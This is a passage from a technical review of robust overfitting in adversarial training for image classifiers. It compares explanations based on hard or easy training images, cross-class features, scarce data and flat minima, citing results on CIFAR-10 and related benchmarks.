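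Dong and colleagues' proposed remedy, temporal ensembling, provides better evidence for this view. They kept a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalised departures from it. This discourages the network from becoming suddenly confident about an image on which its predictions have long been uncertain. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 52.64% at the best checkpoint to 44.92% at the end without the penalty, but only from 55.79% to 54.83% with it. Under AutoAttack, the penalty raised final accuracy from 41.84% to 49.62%. However, the penalty applies to easy and hard images alike, so it would also work if the problem were overconfidence in general.

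Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion by removing images from training. Overfitting still occurred when they removed images with a large adversarial loss at about epoch 100, just before it normally begins, but it disappeared when they instead removed images with a small loss, starting at the beginning of training. They concluded that the overfitting comes from images that remain easy to classify under attack. As the network becomes more robust, the attack on these images is too weak for the network to learn anything useful from them.

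The two removals differed in more than their starting points. Removing an image once its loss is small stops the network from fitting it further, which amounts to early stopping for each image and could prevent overfitting regardless of which images cause it. Yu and colleagues also separated images that had a small loss before the learning rate dropped from those whose loss became small afterwards, and most of the overfitting came from the later group. A hard image that the network memorises after epoch 100 would also belong to that group. The two explanations can therefore overlap, although the failure of large-loss image removal to prevent overfitting does not fit easily with Dong and colleagues' explanation.

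A third explanation is that the network stops using features that classes share. In CIFAR-10, for example, both automobiles and trucks have wheels. Wheels help the network distinguish an automobile from a frog or a horse, but they also raise the score for "truck", and the loss penalises any probability on that class when the label is one-hot. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that a network learns shared features early, while the loss is high. They suggest that it can later lower its training loss further by relying on features that only one class has, but that this makes it less robust on new images.

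To measure this, Wei and colleagues look at the last layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features. Write $g_k(x)$ for the strength of feature $k$ and $W_{ik}$ for its weight in the score for class $i$. For attacked test images from class $i$, they average the list of contributions

$$A_i = \big(g_1(x)W_{i1},\; g_2(x)W_{i2},\; \ldots\big)$$

and compare the lists for each pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Adding up the positive similarities over all ordered pairs of different classes gives a single score. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, so the highest possible score is 90.

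In the table below, each cell gives the similarity score, followed by robust accuracy, for an 18-layer network.

| Stage of training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7; 36.9% | 15.6; 29.8% | 14.4; 23.8% |
| Best checkpoint | 25.6; 47.8% | 18.9; 38.7% | 17.5; 31.3% |
| Last checkpoint | 9.0; 42.5% | 8.7; 34.1% | 8.4; 28.1% |

In every column, the score rises until the best checkpoint and falls sharply by the end of training. Wei and colleagues found the same decline on CIFAR-100, under $\ell_2$ attacks, and in a different type of network, a vision transformer. The decline was much smaller with knowledge distillation, in which a previously trained network supplies softer labels. Softer labels also explain why temporal ensembling works, without reference to hard images.

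Still, the score does not track robustness very closely. At all three perturbation bounds, the last checkpoint has a much lower score than the network at epoch 10 but is several points more robust. Losing shared features may explain part of the late decline, but other changes during training must outweigh it over the whole run. Wei and colleagues also point out that overfitting weakens at very large ε, in line with the smaller loss of shared features. The loss of accuracy does shrink from 5.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but it stays between 10% and 12% of the best accuracy at all three bounds.

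Their theoretical argument is weaker than the measurements. It concerns three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the others. Every feature that is present has average strength μ and noise of standard deviation σ. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the class-specific features and $w_2$ to the shared ones. Minimising the adversarial loss, with a penalty on large weights, sets $w_2$ to zero once ε exceeds a threshold, which works out at

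$$\epsilon_0 = \tfrac12\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right).$$

A second theorem is meant to show that dropping the shared features is a mistake. It holds when the true class competes with one rival at a time, because a shared feature then adds independent evidence. But to classify an input correctly, the true class has to beat both rivals at once, so the weaker of two noisy shared features decides the outcome. In this model, training drops the shared features at $\epsilon_0$, the same point above which giving them a little weight lowers the chance of beating both rivals. The analysis also averages the loss over the whole data distribution, so it contains no finite training set to overfit.

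### When adversarial training is worse than ordinary training

With very few training examples, minimising the adversarial loss can produce a less robust model than standard training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang prove this for a linear classifier in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022). Each input has $d$ coordinates. The first is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the rest are random noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so a classifier that used this coordinate alone would never make a mistake.

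Suppose there are fewer than $d-1$ training examples. The noise coordinates then offer plenty of ways to tell the examples apart. Training against an attack of size $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ moves every example towards the true boundary, which makes the useful coordinate look weaker, so the classifier relies more on noise. Its robust test error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2 - \epsilon_{\text{train}}}{\varphi}\right),$$

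where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity φ doesn't depend on $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$, and it tends to shrink as the number of examples grows. The error therefore rises steadily with the strength of the training attack.

For instance, with $r/2 = 6$, 1,000 coordinates with unit noise, 50 training examples and a test attack of size 4.5, φ is about 3. Ordinary training gives a robust test error of about 2%. Adversarial training with the matching attack gives about 30%, even though the resulting classifier labels every perturbed training example correctly. With 500 examples, φ falls to roughly 0.7 and the robust test error after adversarial training falls to about 1.5%.

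Experiments with image networks showed the same pattern. Clarysse and colleagues trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could place a 2 × 2-pixel black square anywhere in the image. They also used photographs of water birds and land birds, in which the attacker could blur the bird or change its lighting. Adversarial training increased the robust error when data were scarce, even with early stopping, and reduced it when there were enough data. For the lighting attack, it began to help at about 200 training images.

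Unlike the usual small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, these attacks visibly remove information about the class, so the result doesn't directly apply to the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark. But it does show that when data is scarce, the adversarial training loss can be a misleading target even if the model minimises it perfectly.

### More data and larger networks

If scarce data cause the overfitting, more data should help more than penalties do. Rice and colleagues tested this by drawing half of each training batch from 500,000 additional images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. The lowest robust test error of the 18-layer network fell from 46.7% to 40.2%, a far bigger improvement than any regulariser gave. The severe late rise in error also disappeared. The choice of checkpoint still mattered, because the test error fluctuated over a range of almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, even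 after training error had levelled off. It averaged 47.1% at the end.

Generated images can serve the same purpose. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used pictures from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Without any external dataset, they reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 4.58 points above the previous record on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models. On CIFAR-100, they reached 42.67%, an improvement of 8.03 points. They attribute these gains to a newer generator that makes more realistic pictures, so the quality of the extra data matters as well as the quantity.

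A network that keeps seeing new images has little chance to memorise any of them, so its training and test errors should be close. Training loss would then be the limit on robustness again. An accuracy of 70.69% corresponds to a robust test error of 29.31%. If the training error were 2 points lower, at about 27%, closing the gap would gain only those 2 points. Any larger improvement would require a better fit to the training images. A better optimiser might provide that fit, but so might a larger network with a lower $J^*$.

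Diffusion models may also help for reasons largely unrelated to the amount of data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), classifiers became more robust across several datasets when training also aligned their internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This alignment changes the training objective, so it is hard to attribute the gain to either a smaller generalisation gap or lower optimisation error.

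The effect of network size is harder to reconcile with a simple overfitting account, in which a close fit to the training set is harmful in itself. Wider networks can fit the training set more closely, yet among the largest models Rice and colleagues tested, the wider one was more robust. Doubling the width of the 28-layer network from 10 to 20 times the standard size lowered robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end of training. Both networks overfitted, so robust test error rose with longer training but fell with greater width, although both changes allow a closer fit.

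### A small gap does not make a model robust

A method can reduce the robust generalisation gap by preventing the network from learning. Rice and colleagues saw this with their strongest weight penalties, which made the training and test curves coincide but gave a higher test error than milder penalties. Filtering the data can have a similar drawback. Dong and colleagues tested co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other to avoid noisy labels. It cut the fall in accuracy late in training, measured under ten-step PGD, from 7.72 points to 0.75, but the best checkpoint was slightly less robust than with plain training (51.27% against 52.64%).

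In a more extreme case, Yu and colleagues tried to stop the network from fitting easy images too closely. Whenever the adversarial loss on an image fell below 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the true class, they scaled it back up to 1.5. This made the training updates from easy images larger, which kept the network from fitting them closely. Under 20-step PGD, robust accuracy was 56.90% at its peak and 56.87% at the end, so overfitting seemed to have disappeared. But under AutoAttack, the best accuracy was 28.12%, compared with 47.99% for plain adversarial training. Yu and colleagues explain that scaling the loss makes a network vulnerable to attacks that rescale its output scores. They had designed this version to test their explanation of overfitting. A second version, which perturbs the weights and belongs with the flatness methods, did improve accuracy under AutoAttack.

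*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to 222 models with a benchmark called PRBench, which covers 13 training methods, seven datasets and ten architectures. The paper focuses mainly on probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation within the bound. A model can have high probabilistic robustness and still fail against an attacker, who needs only one harmful perturbation. Several of the methods target this weaker goal directly by training on randomly perturbed inputs instead of the worst ones.

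The methods aimed at probabilistic robustness consistently had lower generalisation error and higher accuracy on unaltered inputs than adversarial training. In most cases, however, adversarial training gave better adversarial robustness and even better probabilistic robustness than the methods designed for it. If low generalisation error were enough to make a model robust, those methods should have produced the more robust models.

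Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a larger gap from adversarial training. Their upper limit on its generalisation error grows with the number of training steps. It also includes a term that increases with the perturbation bound and does not vanish as the training set grows. This term reflects the abrupt changes in the gradient that also make the adversarial loss hard to minimise. But the actual gap can be far below an upper limit, so the benchmark results are stronger evidence than the theorem.

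If a method has a smaller gap between training and test error on attacked inputs but still makes more mistakes on attacked test inputs, it must also make more mistakes on attacked training inputs, provided that all errors are measured with the same attack. Wherever this holds in PRBench, adversarial training makes fewer mistakes on attacked test inputs because it fits the perturbed training inputs better, by enough to outweigh its larger gap. The optimisation view predicts this difference in robust training error. However, the result doesn't show a difference in optimisation error, because methods that train on random perturbations minimise a different objective and may never have come close to the minimum of the adversarial one.

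## The view that flat minima decide robustness

The weights that fit the training images best are rarely the weights that would fit the test images best, and the flatness view starts from this mismatch. Suppose, for simplicity, that the test loss forms the same valley as the training loss but lies a distance $s$ away in weight space. At the bottom of the training valley, the test loss is then higher than the training loss by

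$$\tfrac12 \lambda s^2,$$

where λ is the curvature. With a shift of 0.1, the increase is 0.005 if λ is 1 and 0.5 if λ is 100. Methods that end in wide valleys should therefore lose less robustness between training and test. On this view, early stopping, extra data and good regularisers all work because they lead to wide valleys.

The argument is about the robust generalisation gap, not how low the training loss is at the minimum, so a model at a very flat minimum can still be poor.

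### The usual generalisation bound

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, back the argument with a PAC-Bayes bound, a kind of theorem that limits the average error of a classifier whose weights contain random noise. Let $\hat R(w)$ be the robust training error and $R(w)$ the robust error expected on new inputs. Add Gaussian noise $u$ with standard deviation σ to every weight. With probability at least $1-\tau$ over the choice of $N$ training examples,

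$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)] \le \hat R(w) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)] - \hat R(w)\Big) + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{2N}{\tau}\right)}.$$

The bracket in the middle is the flatness term. It is the average rise in training error when the weights move at random.

The bound guarantees less than its use in this debate suggests. It applies to the noisy classifier, not the noiseless one that people deploy. Its first two terms add up to the noisy classifier's training error, so a flat model that fits the training data poorly gets a high bound. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a sharp model may still have a low test error.

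The bound is also far too loose for real networks. An 18-layer residual network has about 11 million weights. If the noise vector is as long as the weight vector, the first term under the root, before division by $N$, is 5.5 million. With 50,000 training images, the last part of the bound is then about 42, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Wu and colleagues set σ to α times the length of the weight vector and treat this last part as a constant. They print $1/(2\alpha)$ where the formula gives $1/(2\alpha^2)$, which makes the constant look much smaller than it is. The theorem is therefore a reason to investigate flatness, but support for the flatness view has to come from experiments.

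### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues designed a method that seeks flat regions directly. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) replaces the usual objective with

$$\min_w \max_{v} J(w+v), \qquad \|v_\ell\| \le \gamma \|w_\ell\| \text{ for every layer } \ell.$$

The weights now have an adversary of their own, which may change each layer by a small fraction γ of that layer's length. For each batch, training goes through three steps:

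1. Ten-step PGD perturbs the images, using the current weights.
2. With these images fixed, one gradient step changes the weights in the direction that raises the average loss of the batch. If the change to a layer exceeds the limit, the algorithm shrinks it to fit.
3. The algorithm computes the loss gradient at the perturbed weights $w+v$ and applies it to the original weights $w$.

The complete update is

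$$w \leftarrow w - \mu\, \nabla J_{\text{batch}}(w+v).$$

Each image has its own perturbation, but the whole batch shares a single $v$. One weight step per batch was enough, and it added about 8% to the training time. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models that handle images and text together, still describes the same steps.

AWP can lead to a flatter minimum with a higher training loss. Suppose a valley has curvature $\lambda$ and minimum training loss $J_0$, and the adversary can move the weights by a distance $r$. The lowest AWP loss in that valley is $J_0 + \tfrac12\lambda r^2$. With $r = 0.1$, this is 0.6 for a narrow valley with $J_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, and 0.35 for a wide valley with $J_0 = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 10$. Minimizing the AWP loss therefore favors the wide valley, although its training loss is three times as high.

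Wu and colleagues tested the method on 18-layer networks under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Data | Best, plain | Best, AWP | Final, plain | Final, AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36% | 59.12% | 44.49% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 55.39% | 44.44% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 30.71% | 20.82% | 30.28% |

The best CIFAR-10 figure with AWP comes from a run with γ = 0.005, while the final figures come from runs with γ = 0.01. The gains are much larger for the final models than for the best checkpoints, so AWP mostly prevents robust overfitting. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. But AWP also improved the best checkpoints, whereas none of the regularisers that Rice and colleagues tested did so by more than half a point. The improvement also held under AutoAttack, where AWP raised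 the robust accuracy of wide networks from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES.

In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, AWP made an 18-layer network more robust by making it fit the CIFAR-10 training images less closely. The final model from plain adversarial training had a robust training error of 10.7% and a robust test error of 62.8%. With AWP, these errors were 43.1% and 54.3%. AWP roughly quadrupled the training error, raising it by 32.4 points, but it shrank the gap between training and test error by 40.9 points, so the test error fell by 8.5 points.

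Early stopping would have brought most of that gain. The plain network's early-stopped checkpoint had a robust test error of 54.6%, and the AWP network's had 53.6%. Stutz and colleagues evaluated on only 1,000 test images, so a one-point difference is weak evidence by itself, though it is in the same direction as the larger difference Wu and colleagues found.

Narrowing the gap stops improving test robustness once the model fits the training images too poorly. When Wu and colleagues raised γ to 0.02, they got their flattest landscape and smallest gap, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. They also found that early-stopped adversarial training had a flatter landscape and a smaller gap than TRADES or training with extra unlabelled images, yet it was not the most robust method, because it classified only about 60% of the attacked training images correctly. They concluded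 that a flat landscape narrows the gap but helps test robustness only if training robustness is high enough, which is a much weaker claim than that flatness decides robustness.

### Flatness across 19 methods

Wu and colleagues judged flatness by looking at plots. Stutz and colleagues replaced the plots with two numbers. Let $\nu$ be a change to the weights whose length in each layer is at most ξ times the length of that layer. With the loss $J$ measured on attacked test images, the two measures are

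$$\text{average-case: } \mathbb{E}_\nu[J(w+\nu)] - J(w), \qquad \text{worst-case: } \max_\nu J(w+\nu) - J(w).$$

A high value of either measure means a sharp minimum. For the average-case measure, they drew ten random changes with ξ = 0.5, which is half the length of each layer. For the worst-case measure, they searched for the most harmful change with ξ = 0.00075. The second limit has to be hundreds of times smaller because the loss climbs steeply in the worst directions.

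The study compared plain adversarial training with AWP, TRADES, extra unlabelled images, self-supervision, weight averaging, several kinds of regularisation and data augmentation, and different learning-rate schedules and activation functions. Across all the models, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss (0.87 on ranks), while worst-case sharpness had a correlation of only 0.54. A straight line therefore accounts for 72% of the variation in robust test loss with the average-case measure and 29% with the worst-case one (the squares of 0.85 and 0.54). This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind AWP, which protects against the worst weight change.

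Stutz and colleagues report that flatness goes with both a lower test loss and a smaller gap. Their results for individual methods suggest that it is more closely linked to the gap than to test loss. The table shows six of the 19 methods. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat minima, and SiLU is a smooth replacement for the ReLU unit.

| Method | Average-case sharpness | Robust training error | Gap | Robust test error |
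|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 43.2% | 5.7 points | 48.9% |
| AWP | 0.35 | 43.1% | 11.2 points | 54.3% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 15.8% | 40.9 points | 56.7% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 46.1% | 12.5 points | 58.6% |
| SiLU units | 1.71 | 5.6% | 54.4 points | 60.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 10.7% | 52.1 points | 62.8% |

Stutz and colleagues don't report correlations for the errors, but readers can calculate them from the published figures. Across the 19 final models, average-case sharpness correlates at about 0.86 with the gap and 0.66 with robust test error. It correlates at about −0.86 with robust training error, so the flat models are mostly those that fit the training images badly. Robust training error correlates at about −0.75 with robust test error. In this set of models, higher training error therefore predicts robustness slightly better than flatness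 does.

Stutz and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups by the robust test error of the final model. The least robust group was on average three times as sharp as the most robust one. With early stopping, however, the least robust group's average test error fell from 61.0% to 54.4%, lower than the middle group's 56.0% and close to the most robust group's 53.6%. So the flatness of the final model mainly separates methods that overfit by the end of training from methods that don't.

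There is some evidence that flatness matters beyond this. Stutz and colleagues also measured early-stopped models from the public RobustBench leaderboard, and these were flatter and more robust than their own. But many of them were also larger networks, so the two groups of models differed in more than flatness.

The row for SiLU units goes against the flatness view. The SiLU network was sharper than the one from plain adversarial training and had a slightly larger gap, but it was more robust because it fitted the attacked training images better. Networks with two similar smooth units, Mish and GELU, showed the same pattern. The optimisation view predicts this combination, although changing the unit also changes the model class and so possibly $J^*$. Cao and colleagues also ask whether flatter models are always more robust, in a comparison of centralised and decentralised training.

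### Flattening without adversarial images

If flatness itself made networks robust, it should help even when training includes no attacks. One can test this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to improve ordinary accuracy. Much like AWP, SAM perturbs the weights in the worst direction within a radius ρ, but it leaves the images unchanged. AWP is in effect SAM combined with adversarial training.

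Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, explain why protection against weight changes might carry over to input changes. A linear layer with weights $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. Changing the input by δ and changing the weights by Δ give

$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W+\Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x.$$

Either way, the next layer receives $Wx$ plus a small disturbance. Later layers that have learned to tolerate one kind of disturbance may also tolerate the other.

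A toy model suggests that the effect is real but small. It has one robust feature, which an attacker can't reverse and which gives the right class with probability $p$. It also has $n$ weak features with mean $\eta$ in the direction of the right class and unit noise, which an attacker can easily reverse. Zhang and colleagues calculate the weight that a linear classifier puts on the robust feature relative to the sum of its weights on the others. For ordinary training, this ratio is

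$$W_R = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}.$$

Adversarial training with bound ε multiplies the ratio by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$. SAM with a small radius ρ multiplies it by about $1 + \tfrac23\rho^2$. If η is 0.1, adversarial training with a bound of 0.05 doubles the ratio, while SAM with a radius of 0.05 raises it by less than 0.2%. With the same η, SAM would need a radius of about 0.41 to match adversarial training with a bound of 0.01.

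The experiments used an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ bound of 32/255, a quarter of the usual 128/255.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| AWP, $\ell_2$ | 89.7% | 86.3% |
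| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 84.5% | 79.5% |
| AWP, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.0% | 80.1% |

SAM raised robust accuracy by 20 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Because SAM doesn't train on attacked images, this gain is hard to explain if flatness has nothing to do with robustness. But the gain depends on the architecture, and was only 2.4 points on a wide residual network and 2.9 on a vision transformer.

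Adversarial training still did far better against this weak attack. On CIFAR-100, even adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 1/255 reached 58.6% accuracy under the attack, compared with 30.1% for the best SAM model, though it lost about six points of ordinary accuracy. When training already included attacked images, also perturbing the weights added only 0.6 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. The SAM results are therefore good evidence that flattening can help, but flattening explains little of the difference in robustness between ordinary and adversarial training.

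### Rescaling the weights

Critics of flatness have long objected that a network's sharpness can change while its outputs stay the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this point about ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the curvature of the loss without changing any of the network's predictions.

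Two networks can compute the same function but have minima of very different sharpness, as an example with two weights shows. Let the output be $b \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(a x)$, the input $x = 1$, the target 1, and the loss half the squared error. All pairs of positive weights with $ab = 1$ compute the same function and give zero loss, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for $a = b = 1$ and about 100 for $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. By rescaling weights in this way, Dinh and colleagues could construct equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharper minima.

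The effect is just as clear in an adversarially trained network. The largest eigenvalue for Stutz and colleagues' baseline was 1,990. Scaling the weights up reduced it to 505 and scaling them down increased it to 7,936, but neither change affected robustness. They also found no correlation between the largest eigenvalue and robustness across models.

Making perturbations proportional to the size of the weights avoids this objection. In the example, increasing $a$ and $b by 10% each multiplies their product by 1.21 whatever their sizes, so both settings are equally sharp by this measure. Wu's group, Stutz and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues all scale their perturbations to the layer or filter, and Stutz and colleagues confirmed that the loss curves of the rescaled networks then coincide.

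*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) interprets a flatter loss plot as a sign of higher robust accuracy. However, its formula scales each random direction to length 1, regardless of the size of the weights. A network with larger weights can then look flatter simply because the same step is a smaller fraction of its weights.

Even when sharpness is scaled correctly, flatness isn't necessary for good generalisation. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat models generalised perfectly on synthetic tasks, and the geometry of the decision boundary accounted for the difference in sharpness. Some problems may need a function that changes quickly.

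### Correlation and cause

Flatness and robustness can be correlated across training methods because the methods change something else that affects both. One obvious candidate is poor fit to the training images, which closely follows flatness in the data from Stutz and colleagues. Another is overconfidence. When a network is confidently wrong, the cross-entropy loss is roughly the difference between two output scores, so scaling up all the scores by the same factor raises both the loss on misclassified images and how much that loss changes when the weights move. This could produce part of the correlation between sharpness and robust test loss without affecting robust test error.

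Research on ordinary training gives further reason for caution. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 proposed predictors of generalisation across many combinations of datasets and training settings, and none ranked models reliably in every setting. Some did well in most settings, and averages had hidden their failures in the others. *Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2025) reports that small changes in training can greatly alter such measures while barely affecting test performance, which makes it hard to tell whether a measure reflects a cause of good generalisation.

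Defenders of the flatness view can answer that their evidence includes interventions as well as correlations. AWP deliberately flattens the loss landscape, and robustness improves. Stutz and colleagues varied the settings within individual methods, such as the strength of AWP or of weight decay, and the flatter versions generally had a lower robust test loss. These results rule out the possibility that the link is just a coincidence that arises from comparing unrelated methods.

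But the interventions that flatten the landscape also change how well the network fits its training data, and an experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that this fit affects robustness. They trained some networks with random weight perturbations instead of the worst-case ones used in AWP. Random perturbations flattened the landscape only when they were very large, with γ at 0.6 or more. At γ = 1, they made it about as flat as AWP did at γ = 0.005. AWP raised robust test accuracy, but the random perturbations lowered it because they were so large that the network couldn't fit the attacked training images.

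*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* reports a similar limit for AWP itself. Small weight perturbations improved the robustness of the best checkpoint, but larger ones reduced it significantly. The paper attributes the reduction to the network using some of its capacity to resist the weight changes, which leaves less for resisting attacks on the images.

The shifted-valley picture also relies on a weak assumption, that the test valley has the same shape as the training valley. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares the two on CIFAR-100 for models trained to withstand changes to their weights, without adversarial images. One model trained with random weight noise had a flatter minimum on training images than any of the SAM models, but two of the SAM models were flatter on test images. So the width of a training valley doesn't reliably predict how much the loss will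 rise on new data.

### A theorem on what flatness can guarantee

The arguments so far don't explain how flatness, which describes what happens when the weights change, would protect against an attacker who changes the image. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) connect the two mathematically and find that flatness gives protection only close to the images used to measure it.

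They split a network into a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into a list of features, and a last layer with weights $w$, which turns the features into class scores. For one image, they define relative sharpness as the squared length of $w$ times the sum of the curvatures of the loss with respect to $w$. For the cross-entropy loss, this works out at

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \;\cdot\; \sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j) \;\cdot\; \|\varphi(x)\|^2,$$

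where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$.

Suppose an attacker moves an image by a distance of at most $d$. If $L$ is the fastest rate at which the features can change, they move by at most $Ld$. The last layer is linear, so a small change in the features has the same effect on the scores as a suitable small change in $w$. Its relative size is at most $Ld/r$, where $r$ is the smallest length of the feature list. A Taylor expansion of the loss in $w$ then limits how much the attack can raise it:

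$$\text{increase in loss} \;\le\; \frac{L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa\, d^2 + \frac{k m L^6}{24 r^3}\, d^3.$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes and $m$ the number of features. Lower sharpness reduces the first term, so the loss stays low over a larger distance. The second term doesn't depend on sharpness at all. Even with κ = 0, the bound allows an increase of $c$ once the attacker can move the image by

$$d = \frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24c}{km}\right)^{1/3}.$$

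With ten classes, 512 features, $c = 0.69$, $r = L$ and images scaled to a length of at most 1, this distance is about $0.15/L$. In real networks $L$ is usually large, so the guaranteed distance is tiny. Walter and colleagues do not offer the bound as a practical guarantee.

The bound also assumes that the loss gradient is zero for the given image, because it leaves out the first-order term of the expansion. Trained networks satisfy this only approximately. With cross-entropy, the gradient is zero only if the network gives the true class a probability of exactly 1, which no finite weights can produce. The approximation is reasonable for a very confident network but worse for adversarially trained ones, which tend to be less confident.

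### Flat regions around wrong answers

Because the formula for κ contains the predicted probabilities but not the true label, a confidently wrong network is as flat by this measure as a confidently right one. In a two-class problem, the middle factor is 0.5 when both classes have probability 0.5, and about 0.02 when one has 0.99, whether or not that class is the right one.

Walter and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained 18-layer network using ten-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 and measured relative sharpness after every step. Sharpness rose quickly to a peak as the image crossed the decision boundary, then dropped almost to zero while the loss kept increasing. They call the flat region beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley".

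Walter and colleagues also changed the sharpness of a network without retraining it, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor between 0.25 and 50. Larger factors push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and so reduce κ, but the predicted classes stay the same. They first used a very weak attack, with an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.025, and measured the loss along its path. With large factors, the loss barely changed at first, then rose sharply at a certain distance from the image. Images with lower sharpness at the start generally had wider flat regions around them, which is consistent with the theorem.

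Such flatness can be misleading even under a stronger attack. Under PGD with a bound of 8/255, the original network had a robust accuracy of 0%. Multiplying the last layer by 100 raised this to 93%, the same as its accuracy on unaltered images. The network had not become robust, since adversarial examples made for the original version fooled the rescaled versions every time. PGD failed because the gradients had become too small to follow. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack's ratio-based loss to avoid this failure.

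The usual answer to the rescaling objection is to make perturbations proportional to the weights, which cancels rescalings that leave the network's function unchanged. It doesn't cancel the effect of multiplying the last layer by a factor, because that changes the probabilities, though not the decisions. Walter and colleagues prove that, for correctly classified images, a broad family of curvature-based sharpness scores goes to zero as the factor grows.

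A supporter of the flatness view could fairly reply that these experiments measure the curvature of the ordinary loss, whereas Wu's group and Stutz and colleagues measure how much the adversarial loss rises. In the Uncanny Valley, the curvature is close to zero but the slope is not, because the loss on a confidently misclassified image is almost linear in the scores. The loss therefore still changes when the weights do. A measure based on changes in adversarial loss would not count such a region as flat merely because its curvature is low, provided the attack is strong enough to find the adversarial examples.

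Walter and colleagues repeated the weak-attack experiment on an adversarially trained network, using a bound 20 times as large. The regions of stable loss were about 20 times as wide as in the ordinary network. The curvature at the last layer was similar, at about 1.0 compared with 0.6 in the ordinary network, so the more robust network was, if anything, slightly sharper by this measure.

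## When training losses can be compared between methods

The recorded training loss can only understate the adversarial risk, because the attack may miss the worst perturbations. The amount by which it does so is the shortfall of the inner maximisation:

$$S(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} Q(w;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i) - Q(w;\, x_i+\hat\delta_i,\, y_i)\Big].$$

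The recorded loss is then

$$J_{\text{rec}}(w) = J(w) - S(w).$$

A low recorded loss can therefore come from a good model or from an attack that works badly on that model. Using the same attack in two runs doesn't solve the problem, because the shortfall depends on the weights as well as on the attack. When two methods have the same objective, model class and data, the lowest reachable loss cancels, but the shortfalls don't:

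$$J(w_a) - J(w_b) = \big(J_{\text{rec}}(w_a) - J_{\text{rec}}(w_b)\big) + \big(S(w_a) - S(w_b)\big).$$

In this invented example, a stronger attack reverses the order of two models.

| Model (invented) | Recorded loss, one-step attack | Loss, 50-step PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.35 | 3.10 |
| G | 1.30 | 1.40 |

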